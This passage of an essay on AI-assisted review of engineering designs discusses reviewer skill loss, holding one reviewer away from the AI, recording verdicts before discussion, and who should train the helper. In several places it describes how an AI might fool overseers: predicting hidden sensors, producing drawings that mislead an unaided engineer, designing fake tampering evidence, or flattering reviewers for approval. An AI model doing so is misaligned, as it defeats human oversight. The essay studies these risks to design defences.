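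The main argument for caution, apart from manipulation and shared errors, is that people may lose skills they stop using. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without AI in the three months afterwards.

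Critics pointed out that the study wasn't a randomised trial, so the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The number of colonoscopies also nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, so fatigue alone might explain why doctors found fewer growths. Three months seems a short time to lose a skill that takes thousands of procedures to build. The study is a reason to measure unaided skill, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

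Even a modest loss of skill would matter for oversight. If reviewers' unaided accuracy fell from 70 to 60 per cent, the accuracy of their majority vote would fall from 78 to 65 per cent. Nobody would notice the loss while the helper was working well. As a precaution, reviewers could judge some designs without help every month, as pilots practise flying by hand. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, practice improved people's unaided accuracy, so these sessions might maintain the skill as well as measure it.

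### Keeping one reviewer away from the AI

A held-out observer gets none of the AI's help, so their verdict can serve as a check on the others. Suppose Ana and Ben use the shared helper described above and Cleo works alone. The majority is then right 88.5 per cent of the time, about one percentage point less than the 89.6 per cent when all three use the helper. But all three are wrong on 2.3 per cent of designs instead of 6.4 per cent, a reduction of nearly two-thirds.

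Most of the work comes afterwards, when someone has to investigate Cleo's objections. She opposes both colleagues on about 29 designs in 100 but is right on only 5 of them, and managers who saw this record might start to ignore her. If she were well rested and right 90 per cent of the time, she would oppose them on about 15 designs and be right on 7. Sleep can therefore make a held-out observer more accurate without making her depend on the AI's advice, although someone other than the AI should probably arrange for her to get it.

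The Alignment Research Center considered a similar arrangement for the vault. People would install extra cameras or microphones, never ask the AI to predict what these would record, and look at the recordings before answering questions about the diamond. It objected that the AI might learn to predict the recordings anyway. A better version of the human simulator could predict what every sensor would record, including the hidden ones, and give the answer a person would reach from all the recordings. It might detect the new sensors or infer their positions from people's past actions. It wouldn't have to be certain that a sensor existed, because it could assume one did to be safe.

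Something similar could happen to Cleo. She never talks to the AI system, but she does look at its drawings. A system that can predict what an unaided engineer will conclude from a drawing can produce one that fools her too. Holding her out doesn't prevent this unless she gets her evidence in some other way, such as by testing a prototype.

A reader of the Alignment Research Center's proposal replied that people control what data the AI learns from. If all the data predate the new sensors and contain no sign of plans to install them, the AI is unlikely to prepare for those particular sensors. The reader also suggested, as a half-baked idea, training a model to rely on the new sensors, then replacing their readings with a fixed recording that shows nothing interesting whenever the model scores the AI's plans. The AI would then gain nothing by fooling the new sensors, since their real readings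 could never affect its score.

In the same discussion, ARC agreed that removing knowledge from an AI would make a real difference, but doubted that anyone could remove enough. It would be hard for an intelligent model to know much about human civilisation without knowing that people can build microphones, or much about engineering firms without knowing that they sometimes ask for a second opinion.

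Keeping Cleo's verdicts out of the AI system's training is the part of the reader's idea that carries over best to the office. Training would then not reward the system for fooling her in particular, though it might still fool her if it learned to fool engineers in general. Keeping her verdicts out is hard, because if Cleo rejects a design and the developers adjust the system until she stops objecting, they have trained it on her approval by hand. After several rounds they may have selected a system that is good at getting designs past Cleo, and they would need a new held-out observer.

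Asking another AI to help Cleo find hidden problems isn't a complete solution either. The Alignment Research Center points out that an AI asked to design an experiment that reveals tampering might design one that does the tampering itself, producing convincing evidence of a problem that didn't exist. People could accept only experiments they fully understand, but that might leave them unable to catch a very capable manipulator.

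### Writing down a verdict before discussion

Reviewers could also record a private verdict before they see any advice or talk to one another, and a second one afterwards. The company would act on the later verdicts but keep the earlier ones. If the reviewers split two to one at first and agreed after talking to the helper, the company could see from the record that the agreement came from the conversation. If the helper's advice moved verdicts towards approval mainly on one kind of joint, engineers would know which designs to test.

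Early verdicts may also show whose opinion deserves more weight. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, modelled how much people change their estimates after seeing other people's, and used this to identify those who resist influence. This fits Becker's finding that people with accurate first answers changed them less. Giving more weight to people who resist influence would be riskier with a manipulative helper. A reviewer might refuse to change her mind because she has seen a crack, or because the helper convinced her last month that the joint was safe.

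The drawback is that everyone has to judge each design twice. Reviewers who know they will get AI help later may also put less effort into the first attempt, and once they have written down a judgment, they may be reluctant to admit it was wrong.

Reviewers' first verdicts may not be fully independent even if nobody has discussed the design. Lorenz and colleagues noticed that students' first answers seemed less varied when the students knew others would see them, perhaps because nobody wanted to look foolish. Keeping first verdicts private from colleagues should reduce this effect. But lessons, notes or flattery from earlier weeks will already have shaped how a reviewer judges the new design, and privacy can't undo that.

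### Who should train and choose the helper?

An AI helper trained on reviewers' approval is rewarded for telling them what they like to hear. Developers could instead reward it for statements that turn out to be true, or for improving reviewers' verdicts on items with known answers. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, models rewarded for correctness misled people much less often than models rewarded for approval.

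This removes one incentive to flatter reviewers, but answer keys are scarce and tend to cover easier designs. A helper trained on cracks may be poor at explaining corrosion. A helper rewarded for reviewers' accuracy might also tell useful lies, like the story of the collapsed bridge. And if the company tries five helpers and keeps the one its reviewers enjoy most, it selects for approval even though no developer trained for it.

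Financial auditors have faced a related conflict of interest for decades. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron, also earned large consulting fees from it before Enron collapsed in 2001. The following year, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act barred auditors of American public companies from selling those clients several other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial information systems. An auditor who had set up a client's accounts would be checking their own work, and one who depended on the client's consulting fees would have a reason to overlook problems.

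The simplest equivalent rule in the office is that Ana shouldn't review a joint she helped the AI system design. The sleep schedule, tutoring and shared notes raise a different problem, because the AI system is advising its own auditors. A similar rule would require all that help to come from someone else.

Such a rule protects reviewers from the most direct conflict of interest, but it can deprive them of useful information. The AI system probably has more information about its designs than anyone, and reviewers who couldn't ask it why a beam was so thin might reject a good idea. The rule also covers relationships between organisations, not similarities between models. A helper from a rival company could satisfy it and still miss the same errors as the AI system, or favour its work for the reasons that Goel and colleagues found in AI judges.

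A compromise would let the AI system answer reviewers' questions but not teach them how to judge. The reviewers would record their first verdicts and then choose what to ask, and the company would keep the answers so that Cleo or an outside engineer could check them later. Auditors already work in a similar way, since they can't examine a company's accounts without asking its staff for explanations. The system would still have some influence, because it would decide how to answer, but its answers and the reviewers' first verdicts would be on record.
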